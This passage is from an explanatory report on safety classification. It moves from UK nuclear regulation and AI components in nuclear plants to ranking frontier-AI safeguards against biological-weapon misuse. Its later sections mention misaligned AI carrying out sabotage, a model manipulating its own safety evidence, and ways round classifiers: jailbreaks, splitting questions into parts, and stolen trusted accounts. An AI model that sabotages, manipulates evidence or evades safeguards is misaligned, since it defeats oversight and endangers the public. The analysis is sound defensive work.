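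The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. In a statement that Parliament published in March 2026, ministers promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret tolerable risk. They also promised legislation for a Commission on Nuclear Regulation to resolve issues that involve several regulators. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported in September that ONR supported the Commission and had set up a group to settle disagreements between regulators earlier. The government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

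### Fears of weaker protection

Some critics think the reforms could lower standards without anyone openly deciding to. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, a legal commentary from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, warns that treating caution as inefficiency could change the baseline for judging what is proportionate. It also asks how far ministers can lawfully steer a regulator that is meant to be independent of political and economic pressure.

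The danger to classification would be gradual. An operator might argue that a Class 1 pump was disproportionate, and an inspector under pressure to approve projects faster might accept Class 2. Each such decision could look reasonable, while the plant as a whole lost much of its safety margin. Separating categories from classes gives some protection, because an operator who wants a cheaper pump still has to record that its function is in Category A. Later inspectors can then see the shortfall.

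Campaign groups raised similar concerns with the energy department, DESNZ. DESNZ's *NGO Minutes May 2026* (2026) record a question about which country's standards Britain would not follow, and the answer that Britain will stay aligned with the IAEA's standards. This is only limited reassurance about classes, because Britain could move the long-term cooling pump from Class 1 to Class 2 and still follow SSG-30.

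In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers argue that a focus on outcomes will strengthen safety. Fingleton argues more specifically that long, technical safety cases can hide the important points from the people who run the plant. But the report also warns that simplification without an understanding of risk could become an excuse for shortcuts, a danger that both sides recognise.

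### What is known about cost and safety

There is reasonably good evidence that British requirements can be expensive. Hinkley Point C has extra cabinets and floors, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved money by arguing for lighter requirements. However, the Taskforce chose its examples to illustrate problems and successes, and left out references to the supporting evidence to protect the people who supplied it. The examples show that large costs occur, but not how often they occur or what share of them comes from classification.

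Whether a cost is disproportionate also depends on the benefit, which is much harder to estimate. Suppose the analogue system at Hinkley Point C cost £300 million, and an accident that it could prevent would cost £200 billion. Each of the two reactors runs for 60 years and has one fault a year that needs protection. If the analogue system would almost always work, its value depends on how likely the two computerised systems are to fail together:

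| Chance that both computerised systems fail on a demand | Expected accident cost avoided | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | £240 million | 1.25 |
| 10⁻⁶ | £24 million | 12.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ | £2.4 million | 125 |

Fingleton reports that, in practice, when the risk is at ONR's basic safety level, an operator can reject a measure only if its cost is more than about 10 times its benefit. This factor falls to one at the basic safety objective. In the top row, an operator near the basic safety level would have to install the system even though its cost slightly exceeds its benefit. Recommendation 8 could change the outcome in cases like this. In the other two rows, the operator could reject the system even with the factor of 10.

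The figures are only illustrative, and discounting future benefits would make the system look less worthwhile. But they show that the argument depends mainly on how often two computerised systems fail together. That question is still open, and the price of the cabinets doesn't settle it.

There is even less evidence about whether a higher class makes equipment safer in practice. Neither Fingleton nor ONR compares the failure rates of similar items in different classes. Britain's good safety record does not answer the question, because severe accidents are too rare. If each of Britain's nine operating power reactors had a severe accident once in 10,000 years on average, the country would expect one about every 1,100 years. Decades without an accident are therefore consistent with that rate as well as with a rate of once in 100,000 years per reactor.

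Classes could be compared directly for ordinary equipment. Many sites probably have similar pumps in different classes, and operators already record test failures and repairs. If operators pooled those records with purchase and maintenance costs, and allowed for differences in age and use, they could estimate how much more a higher class costs and how much it improves reliability. The results would be most useful for Classes 2 and 3, where there are enough failures to compare. For Class 1, a large part of the benefit is confidence that the equipment will work in a severe fault, which routine records cannot measure.

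## Classifying AI components in nuclear facilities

Operators have long records of tests and repairs for pumps, but hardly any for equipment that contains a trained AI model. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

A trained model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from examples. To build one that recognises smoke, engineers give a program thousands of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. An assessor cannot read those numbers as an engineer reads code, but can still take the first steps of classification, because the category depends on the function and the class depends on how much the plant relies on the item.

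### One image classifier, four results

Suppose an operator buys a model that recognises fire in camera pictures. One possible use is in a room of cooling pumps, where detecting a fire in time to save the pumps is a Category A function. The same software could then have any class or none:

| Where the model works | Its role | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A building where a fire could not affect nuclear safety | Protects property | None |
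| The pump room, behind two conventional detection systems | Extra warning | 3 |
| The pump room, behind one conventional detection system | Second means of detection | 2 |
| The pump room, with no other detection | Principal means of detection | 1 |

The class in the last row is a requirement, which the model may not meet. If the operator cannot show that the model has Class 1 reliability, the operator has to install another detector as the principal means, and the model moves up the table to a less demanding role.

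If the model could release water onto the pumps, a false alarm could also cause the loss the model was meant to prevent. The operator would then have to raise the model's class or remove its control over the water.

An assessor classifying an AI component also has to consider its indirect effects on safety. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of AI that analyses turbine maintenance data to find tasks the plant could cut. The AI has no direct safety function, but less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, which could lead to more reactor trips. If reactor trips rose from one a year to three, the plant's protection systems would have to act three times as often.

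### How regulators and their advisers rank uses of AI

None of the recent British work on AI is a formal regulatory position. The three regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. ONR attached a similar warning to its sandbox findings and said that an independent team would assess any real proposal. Two studies that ONR published in 2026 are contractor research by the safety consultancy Adelard and contain suggestions to the regulator.

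CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC divide uses of AI into four regions, according to how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is. Where failure would be serious, much depends on whether there is time to check the AI's output. Engineers can check a safety system design that AI helped produce before anyone builds it, but nobody can check each output in time when AI adjusts a control system from second to second. The plant then depends on the AI working properly, or on a more robust system containing its failures.

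Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) develops both ideas for control and instrumentation. It first relates risk to autonomy:

| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Presents or summarises information | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person has to accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits | Medium |
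| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex sequences of actions | High |

A second table relates risk to the consequence of failure, and to whether monitoring equipment or a person would notice the failure:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings can help an operator decide which AI uses to try first, but the operator still needs ONR's method to find the safety class. The first table gives a low rating to an AI system that only gives advice, yet Adelard accepts that such a system could pose a high risk if it misled staff about a critical operation. The second table gives a lower rating when other equipment can detect the failure, whereas ONR does not normally let other equipment lower a function's category. Adelard also leaves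 out how often the AI fails, because this may be very hard to estimate.

Adelard proposes an assessment framework built on agreed principles, such as security, transparency and human oversight. Assessors would turn each principle into claims and then decide what evidence each claim needs. Operators would introduce AI in stages, starting with the least critical uses:

| Stage | Example | What the operator would have to show |
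|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Maintenance predictions, grouping of alarms | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Some safety risk, easy to limit | An AI trip with a conventional backup | Other equipment can deal with the AI's failures |
| Some safety risk, hard to limit | A neural network that a simpler model can overrule | The plant can tolerate failure, for example because it has a safe state |
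| Safety-critical, tightly constrained | AI under effective human supervision | Using AI keeps the overall risk ALARP |

Adelard advises against sorting the difficulty of assurance into discrete levels, because the difficulty depends on the type of model and changes as research advances. This is compatible with ONR's three classes, because the pump room needs the same reliability whatever technology the operator chooses. That reliability may be easy to prove for a heat detector, hard for a small decision tree and impossible for a large neural network.

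In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase of its route map, which consists of one to two years of research. It expects regulators to accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses in the second phase, within about five years. It lists 11 research needs:

- The industry needs a survey of likely uses, an agreed set of principles, and trials of systems up to limited control before anyone attempts full autonomy.
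- Engineers need better ways to manage changes to AI systems, monitor autonomous systems, manage the risks in training data and make up for the limits of testing. They also need a catalogue of typical AI failures for use in hazard analysis.
- For the people who work with AI, researchers need to define what counts as a useful explanation, which skills operators require, and how a system can help them notice its errors.

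International bodies have added practical material but no new way to assign classes. ONR describes the IAEA's NR-T-1.26 as a broad introduction to AI in nuclear power, covering data, explanation, the human interface and managing a system throughout its life. In April 2026, the IAEA was preparing a further document on safety and security. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has organised its first "RegLab" on AI, an international exercise similar to ONR's sandbox. Such exercises could help an operator reuse evidence abroad, but the three regulators warn that one country's approval of an AI system will not bind another.

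### Where a trained model strains the usual evidence

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that AI components cannot yet reach the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. The first difficulty is specification. Engineers normally write down what software should do and trace each requirement through the design to the code and tests. For a model that inspects welds, nobody can list every pattern of pixels that shows a crack. The training images therefore serve as the specification, and mistakes or gaps in them can affect the model's behaviour.

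Simplicity is the first existing expectation that AI has to meet. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want technology to be as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it might fail. If a heat detector would protect the pump room well enough, the operator has little reason to use a neural network. AI is easier to justify when simpler equipment does the job badly or not at all. Even then, the operator might prefer a decision tree, whose steps a person can follow, to a slightly more accurate model that nobody can explain.

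Representative testing is harder. Engineers usually test conventional software around its boundaries and assume regular behaviour between them, but Adelard warns that AI models can fail far from any obvious boundary. Although random statistical testing does not assume regular behaviour, the three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. Their claim seems too strong for a fixed model with one narrow task. As with other software, 299 tests on representative pictures without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 100 with 95% confidence.

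Making the pictures representative is the difficult part. Plant faults are rare, so there are few real examples, and simulated pictures may lack small details that affect the model. Engineers often divide one collection of data into a training set and a test set, which can hide a flaw common to both. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise a hospital's name printed on X-rays, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. The model could do very well on test X-rays from the same collection and fail at another hospital.

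Existing practice also calls for a fixed configuration. Some AI systems keep learning in service, and Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in their behaviour would be safe. An operator can avoid this problem by freezing the model before use. But retraining it later may change its answer for any picture, including those it used to get right. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a significantly different model. The operator should therefore treat a retrained model as a new item and test it again from the beginning.

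A frozen model can also become less accurate as its surroundings change, for example if a camera lens gets dirty or a new lamp alters the shadows in a room. Adelard expects complete revalidation after any change to the data, model or training process, while ONR found that not every change to a system would need it. The two positions are compatible if the operator can show that a change, such as a new label on a display, does not affect the model or its inputs. Replacing the camera could change the inputs, so it would need much more work.

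Independent assessment is the last of these expectations. Under TAG 46, an operator justifies software through production excellence and independent confidence-building measures. Both are weaker for AI. Good practice in developing models is still unsettled, so compliance with a standard is weaker evidence than it would be for conventional code. Independent engineers can show that the program running the model will not crash, but they often have little except testing with which to assess the model's learned behaviour. Adelard suggests that ONR consider replacing this two-part approach with more detailed claims about particular properties.

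The independent engineers should at least collect their own test images. If they reused the supplier's, both parts of the justification could contain the same mistake. The engineers may also need access to training data that the supplier regards as a commercial secret.

### The sandbox of 2025–26

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and operators work through a realistic proposal before anyone asks for a formal decision. ONR and the Environment Agency ran the first nuclear AI sandbox in 2023. According to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), Adelard developed mock safety, security and environment cases for it. The pilot led to a recommendation that operators explain the benefits of AI compared with traditional technology.

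The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and went into more detail. It covered models that interpret images, which engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. ONR describes three main applications:

| Application | What the model does | Who or what checks it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray films of welds | Separates clear films from those with defects, then picks out the defects that need action | A radiographer reviews films with actionable defects and samples of the rest | Find 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence |
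| Radioactive sludge | Estimates how runny the sludge is from video of falling drops, and advises how far to fill a container | A qualified person decides | Assess at least two drops in every three correctly |
| Mixed waste | Identifies particular items by sight, to separate intermediate-level from low-level waste | A gamma detector checks the items that the model identifies | Keep the manual process's record of no misplaced waste |

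ONR did not assign classes to these applications. Participants tried out parts of a safety case with three main claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. They also studied AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning.

The weld application shows how much work the first two claims involve. The 90% target is the current industry standard. If each defective weld counts as a demand on the model, a model that misses one in 10 is at the weakest end of the Class 3 band. Engineers could support the target by showing that the model detects all of 29 representative defects, but they would also need to know how often it rejects sound welds. The developers trained and tested their models without any defect-free images, so their tests could not measure this.

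Suppose 100 of 10,000 films show actionable defects, and the model finds 90 of them. The other 10 go into the cleared pile. If the radiographer checks a random 5% of that pile, there is about a 60% chance the sample will contain none of the 10. Sampling can reveal a sudden drop in performance, but it will not find most of the defective welds the model missed.

A radiographer working to the same standard might also miss 10 defects, but different radiographers may miss different ones. Every copy of a model would miss the same defects, so if the model tended to miss a particular type of crack, those cracks could go undetected in welds throughout a plant.

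The waste-sorting model has a similar problem. Its current detection performance is about 80%. If it misses 200 of 1,000 intermediate-level items, a gamma detector that checks only the items the model identifies cannot find those 200. The operator would also have to scan the remaining waste to match the record of the manual process.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This conclusion is modest because the participants discussed early designs with limited information, and the sludge model did not yet have a training set. ONR did not determine whether any of the applications would meet safety and environmental requirements, since that depends on their detailed design and how the operator uses them.

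For now, each application will probably need its own evidence framework. Operators still need to decide which changes require revalidation, how to make up for the shortage of images of rare defects, and how to preserve staff skills as people rely more on AI. They remain legally accountable even if they buy a model from a supplier, so they need enough expertise to challenge the supplier's evidence.

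After the 2023 pilot, World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reported a recommendation to assume that existing training data is inadequate for a new operation. The later sandbox concluded that an operator moving a model to another site would have to revalidate the system, but that experience from the first site could speed up the work.

The possible benefits explain the interest in AI. ONR gives estimated benefits of about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new power station and between £100 million and £500 million for the sludge application. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million and remove people from harm. Reducing harm can count towards an ALARP argument, but saving money does not make a risk tolerable.

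### Keeping the model in a low class

The most practical response to these difficulties is to rely on the model as little as possible. Adelard describes three ways to justify an AI component that will sometimes fail. The operator can show that the failure does not matter, that something else will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it introduces. To prevent the harm by other means, the operator can put the model in a low class and limit its effects with a simple system in a higher class.

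Suppose a model replaces the temperature controller of the furnace used as an example in earlier sections, where the trip and bursting discs kept ruptures to one in a million years. The operator may be unable to show that the model meets even the Class 3 limit of about one failure in 10 years. If the model overheated the furnace 10 times a year, ruptures would become 100 times more frequent:

| | Original controller | AI model alone | AI model with a limiter |
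|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to overheat, per year | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Limiter pfd | – | – | 10⁻² |
| Trip and discs, combined pfd | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Ruptures per year | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The limiter is a conventional device that reduces the heating power at a set temperature. It returns the risk to its original level if its failures are independent of those of the trip and the discs, so it needs its own thermometer. It also reduces demands on the trip from 10 a year to one in 10 years. The operator no longer has to understand every way the model might fail, but still needs a cautious estimate of how often the model could command too much heat.

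Besides limiting a model's outputs, the operator has to show that the model performs better than conventional equipment, perhaps by causing fewer temperature swings. Adelard points out that a random number generator could be just as safe within the same limits, so the limits alone do not show that using AI is worthwhile.

This approach works well when engineers can describe the safe region with a few measurements. It becomes harder when a model controls several things at once. Two valve positions might each be safe alone but together starve a pump of water, so the limiter has to cover combinations as well as individual values. If the engineers set very tight limits to be certain of safety, the model may have too little freedom to provide any benefit.

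A limiter also works best when stopping is safe. It can stop a robot from moving towards a glass tank, but it cannot detect a fire that the model has missed. A separate detector can, and if it can protect the room on its own, the operator may not need the model.

The operator might use a second AI model as the check, but the two could fail together if their training data is similar. The first model's confidence score cannot replace this check, because Adelard found little evidence that such scores match the probability of a correct answer. A person with enough time and information to judge the output can help. But after months of correct answers, staff may stop checking carefully and be slow to take control when the model fails.

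For some tasks, engineers can check an answer much more easily than they can find one. A model might propose thousands of layouts for a radiation shield, and conventional software could calculate the dose for each. Most of the proposals could be useless without affecting safety, as long as the calculation is reliable and the engineers reject every design that exceeds the dose limit.

Weld inspection has no such simple check. A device that could reliably check the model's decisions to clear films could inspect the welds itself, and a pressure test can miss small cracks. The operator could instead use the model differently depending on the class of the weld. A radiographer might still read every film from Class 1 pipework, with the model as a second reader, while the model cleared films by itself only for Class 3 pipework. This would save less money, but it would provide a direct comparison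 between the model and the radiographer on thousands of real welds.

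## Applying the method to the assurance of AI systems in general

A nuclear operator first ranks a safety function, then classifies an AI model in the plant according to that ranking. Outside nuclear sites, lawmakers and AI companies have written their own tiers. Most of them start from the AI system itself and classify it by what people use it for, how much computing went into it, or what it can do.

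### What puts an AI system in a tier

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, regulates AI systems partly according to how they are used. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment or the safety components of water and electricity supplies. It imposes light duties or none on most other systems.

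The second trigger is training compute. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Engineers estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would just exceed the threshold.

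A developer can work out the training compute before training starts, but compute is a loose guide to harm. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, a model trained just under the limit would match a model trained two years earlier with nine times as much compute.

AI companies mostly use capability as the trigger for safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how they name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes and also needs safeguards during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical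 capability levels" and provides for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches one.

Anthropic used to attach a set of measures to each level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), these were the AI Safety Level standards, which the company had modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, the company keeps capability thresholds but asks for a "strong case for safety" at each one instead:

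| Subject | Threshold | What a developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of biological or chemical weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel weapons | The model can replace a scarce, world-leading specialist | Well-resourced groups do not either |
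| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The model has enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible | The model will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automated research | The model can replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Even top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

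The right-hand column is much like a list of safety functions, because each entry describes an outcome and leaves the means open. In that respect, Anthropic has moved closer to the nuclear sequence by giving up its levels. The policy's table still lacks the second nuclear ranking, which classifies the measures that deliver those functions. It lists classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security measures side by side without showing which of them the argument depends on most.

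### Integrity levels and safety cases for AI

Debates on AI often cite nuclear power, usually as a model for institutions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the need for global oversight to the IAEA's role, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reports. That comparison concerns who should supervise AI companies, not how much proof each safeguard needs.

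ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024 on AI and functional safety, is closer to classification. Engineers use it to rank an AI component on two scales. The usage level, from A to D, describes how directly the component takes part in a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes whether known methods can show that the component has the properties it needs. The usage level resembles ONR's question about prominence. The technology class has no counterpart in ONR's scheme and is the kind of ranking Adelard advises against.

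Writers on AI safety cases have mostly matched the type of argument to the capability of the model. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four types: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, other measures control it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Developers would rely on the later ones as models grow more capable. Anthropic takes a similar approach to sabotage. At first, its case may be simple and rest on what the model cannot do, but later it has to add monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about the model's behaviour. Once AI does much of the research behind the risk assessment, the company expects "very high evidentiary standards", because a model might have manipulated the evidence.

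The conclusions of these arguments are graded in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. A reader who takes these to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work would put the remaining risk at 2%. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 70% would put it at 0.3%. Both readings are natural, and they differ by a factor of nearly seven. ONR's Class 1 band is wider, covering a factor of 100, but readers know exactly where its limits are.

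### An illustrative case: help towards a biological weapon

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot that must not give anyone serious help towards a biological weapon. The classification below is only an illustration, because ONR did not write its definitions for chatbots.

The developer first states the function without naming a safeguard, for example "prevent people from gaining serious help towards a biological weapon through the service". This wording allows several designs, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or offering advanced biology only to laboratories the developer has vetted. "Refuse dangerous questions" would assume one design, in which the model receives the question, recognises it and declines. Keeping thieves from copying the model is a separate function, because a thief could run the copy without any of the service's safeguards.

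The developer then judges the unmitigated consequence of the service giving such help. That consequence could range from a failed experiment to a pandemic. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

A lot depends on what the model adds to what people could do without it. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way to measure this, in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. Suppose 8 out of 50 succeed with the model and 2 out of 50 without it. The difference is 12 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 24. The trial also cannot measure how many real attackers would follow the steps, or how many people they would kill.

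The category is less uncertain than these numbers. If the model can give serious help, the worst outcome is so severe that the function belongs in Category A on any plausible estimate of how often people will try. If it cannot, the consequences of failure are small and the function may need no category. A capability test therefore fits naturally into the nuclear sequence as evidence about consequences, just as a dose calculation does.

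The developer now ranks the safeguards by how much it relies on them:

| Safeguard | What it does | Role | Initial class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | A separate model checks each answer and blocks dangerous ones | Principal means | 1 |
| Trained refusal | The chatbot declines because of its training | Significant means | 2 |
| Account monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns and close accounts | Other means | 3 |

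The classifier is the better choice of principal means, even though trained refusal usually acts first. Engineers can test the classifier separately, keep it fixed when the chatbot changes, and design the service to send no answer if the classifier stops working. They cannot easily separate trained refusal from everything else the chatbot has learned.

Each class then calls for different evidence:

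| Safeguard | Before release | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier, Class 1 | Biologists agree what counts as serious help. An independent team attacks the classifier with full knowledge of its design. Engineers show that every route to the model passes through it | Continuous attack testing, a full retest after any change, and a justified list of exempt users |
| Trained refusal, Class 2 | Someone outside the training team tests refusal in many languages and formats | A repeat of the tests for every new version, including versions that customers have adapted |
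| Account monitoring, Class 3 | Staff run mock misuse campaigns and time how long detection takes | Checks on missed cases, and a record of which accounts the monitoring does not cover |

Anthropic has published some evidence of the kind that the first row needs. It aimed to build an attack method at least as good at finding jailbreaks, or ways round its classifiers, as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. This is good evidence that the company can search for weaknesses thoroughly. But the comparison ranks one group of attackers against another, and neither result is a failure rate for the classifier.

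At several points the developer has to use judgement where a nuclear operator would have a number:

| Step | Nuclear practice | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Dose to the most exposed person, in mSv | A guess at casualties, from none to millions |
| Demand | Sum of the fault frequencies | An unknown number of serious attempts |
| Category boundary | Lines on a chart | No agreed line |
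| Class 1 reliability | Between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ failures per demand | Time that skilled attackers spend without success |
| Confidence | 4,603 successful random tests for 10⁻³ at 99% | No equivalent, because attackers do not choose at random |

The nuclear charts also depend on judgement, but two engineers can calculate the same dose and place it on the same chart, whereas biologists' estimates of the harm from one leaked answer could differ by a factor of a million.

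So the developer may be able to show that the classifier ought to be in Class 1 but not that it meets the standard for that class. ONR's method is still useful then, because it separates the standard required from the standard achieved. The developer has to record the shortfall and then either look for a further safeguard or stop offering the most dangerous kinds of help to the public.

### Where AI departs from a nuclear plant

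Biological weapons threaten lives, which people can count, but an AI service might also help someone commit fraud, manipulate an election or weaken human control over later models. No common unit covers all of these harms, so a developer cannot draw one chart for them. It could instead describe bands of severity in words, with examples, much as the IAEA sorts failures into three levels. However, the IAEA's levels refer to limits that regulators have already set, and AI regulators have set few.

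The frequency of demand is harder to estimate. Suppose a service has 100 million users. If one in 10 million makes a serious attempt to get past the safeguards each year, there are 10 attackers. If one in a million does, there are 100. Nobody has good data on the true proportion, and it could jump after a widely reported attack, whereas publicity does not change how often a pump is needed.

A nuclear plant also has a limited set of purposes, so a complete list of its functions is a reasonable goal. People use the same chatbot to write code, plan medical treatment and teach chemistry. Under ONR's rule that an item takes the class of its most important function, the whole model would be in Class 1, including harmless abilities such as writing poetry. It makes more sense to do what engineers would do with an AI furnace controller, and assign the high class to a separate device that limits what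 the model can do. The classifier is that device for biology, but there may be none for a risk that no one has foreseen.

Safeguards that look separate may fail together. A developer might build the classifier from the same base model as the chatbot, or train both on examples that leave out the same languages. Suppose a varied set of attacks beats refusal 10% of the time and the classifier 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail in 1 attempt out of 1,000. But if half of the attacks that beat the classifier also beat refusal, both would fail in 5 out of 1,000.

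Frequent releases make safety evidence go out of date sooner. Anthropic was selling version 5.1 of its leading models at the start of September 2026, and had released version 5.2 by 10 November. Its bounties on the biological weapons classifiers covered nearly five months, about twice the time between those versions. Unlike evidence about trained refusal, evidence about a classifier can remain valid when the chatbot changes, provided engineers leave the classifier alone and show that the new model does not write dangerous answers in a form the classifier fails to recognise.

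### When someone is trying to make the system fail

A worn bearing does not look for the weakest pump. Attackers do look for weaknesses, and ONR deals with them separately, in ONR's *Functional Categorisation and Classification of Security Structures, Systems and Components* (2022). The guide covers both physical and cyber protection. It uses three categories, three classes and the same table for converting one into the other, but ONR changes what goes into them:

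| | Safety guide, TAG 94 | Security guide |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the functions | Analysis of faults and hazards | Analysis of the paths an attacker could take, including an insider |
| Basis of the category | Dose and frequency of demand | The vulnerability if the function fails, and the harm from a successful attack |
| Typical functions | Cool the fuel, stop the chain reaction | Detect, delay and assess an intruder; respond to and recover from a cyber attack |
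| Sign of a high class | Low probability of failure on demand | High probability of detection, with several different technologies |

Leaving out frequency is the most useful change for AI. For sabotage, ONR grades material and facilities by the radiological consequences of a worst-case successful attack, so the operator does not have to predict how often anyone will try. By the same reasoning, a developer could put the biological weapons function in Category A without estimating how often people will attempt an attack. However, such a scheme cannot distinguish a likely attack from a far-fetched one with the same result. Nuclear sites limit this problem by planning against a defined threat, called the design basis threat. AI developers have no shared equivalent, though Anthropic makes a start by distinguishing individuals with undergraduate training from teams with millions of dollars.

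Looking for attack paths also reveals routes that a list of safeguards can hide. An attacker could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, so an attacker could also try to become a trusted user or steal one's account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

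Attackers can also try again. At ONR's hypothetical site, guards search 5% of staff as they leave, so an employee who smuggles out material in 20 trips has only a 36% chance of avoiding every search, and a single search can end the scheme. Repetition instead helps someone attacking a chatbot. If a classifier misses one in 100 varied attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then share the method with others. If the company closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success falls to about 5% until the attacker opens another account.

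Account monitoring therefore matters more than its initial Class 3 suggests, because it means attackers face consequences for failed attempts. Treating the case as one of security would be a good reason to raise the monitoring to Class 2, and gaps in it would then matter more. Some businesses want zero data retention, meaning the AI company keeps no record of their conversations, which makes misuse harder to trace. Anthropic plans to resolve this by storing the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Until then, eligible customers can use two of Anthropic's powerful models with zero retention. At a nuclear site, ONR expects the class of a security system to guide what replaces it when it is unavailable. The developer in the example would likewise have to decide what makes up for missing records.

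ONR keeps its usual rule against replacing a Class 1 system with two Class 2 systems, but is more flexible about insider threats, because no single measure fully protects against them. The operator can then give each measure its own class and the combination a higher one. This approach suits AI misuse well, provided the developer treats safeguards that share a weakness as one system. For example, a classifier and a refusal that both fail on the same obscure language would count as one safeguard.

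### Perplexity as a trigger

Under any tiered scheme, someone has to decide when a model needs the full analysis. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a new way to decide this. The core of his proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is that AI companies would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

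Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the pretraining loss. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (sum of ln *p*)

A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for measuring loss, because loss falls whatever the model is learning, while a capability test can find only the abilities that somebody thought to test for.

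It is also a better measure than training compute, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and added that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

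Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported these drawbacks in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

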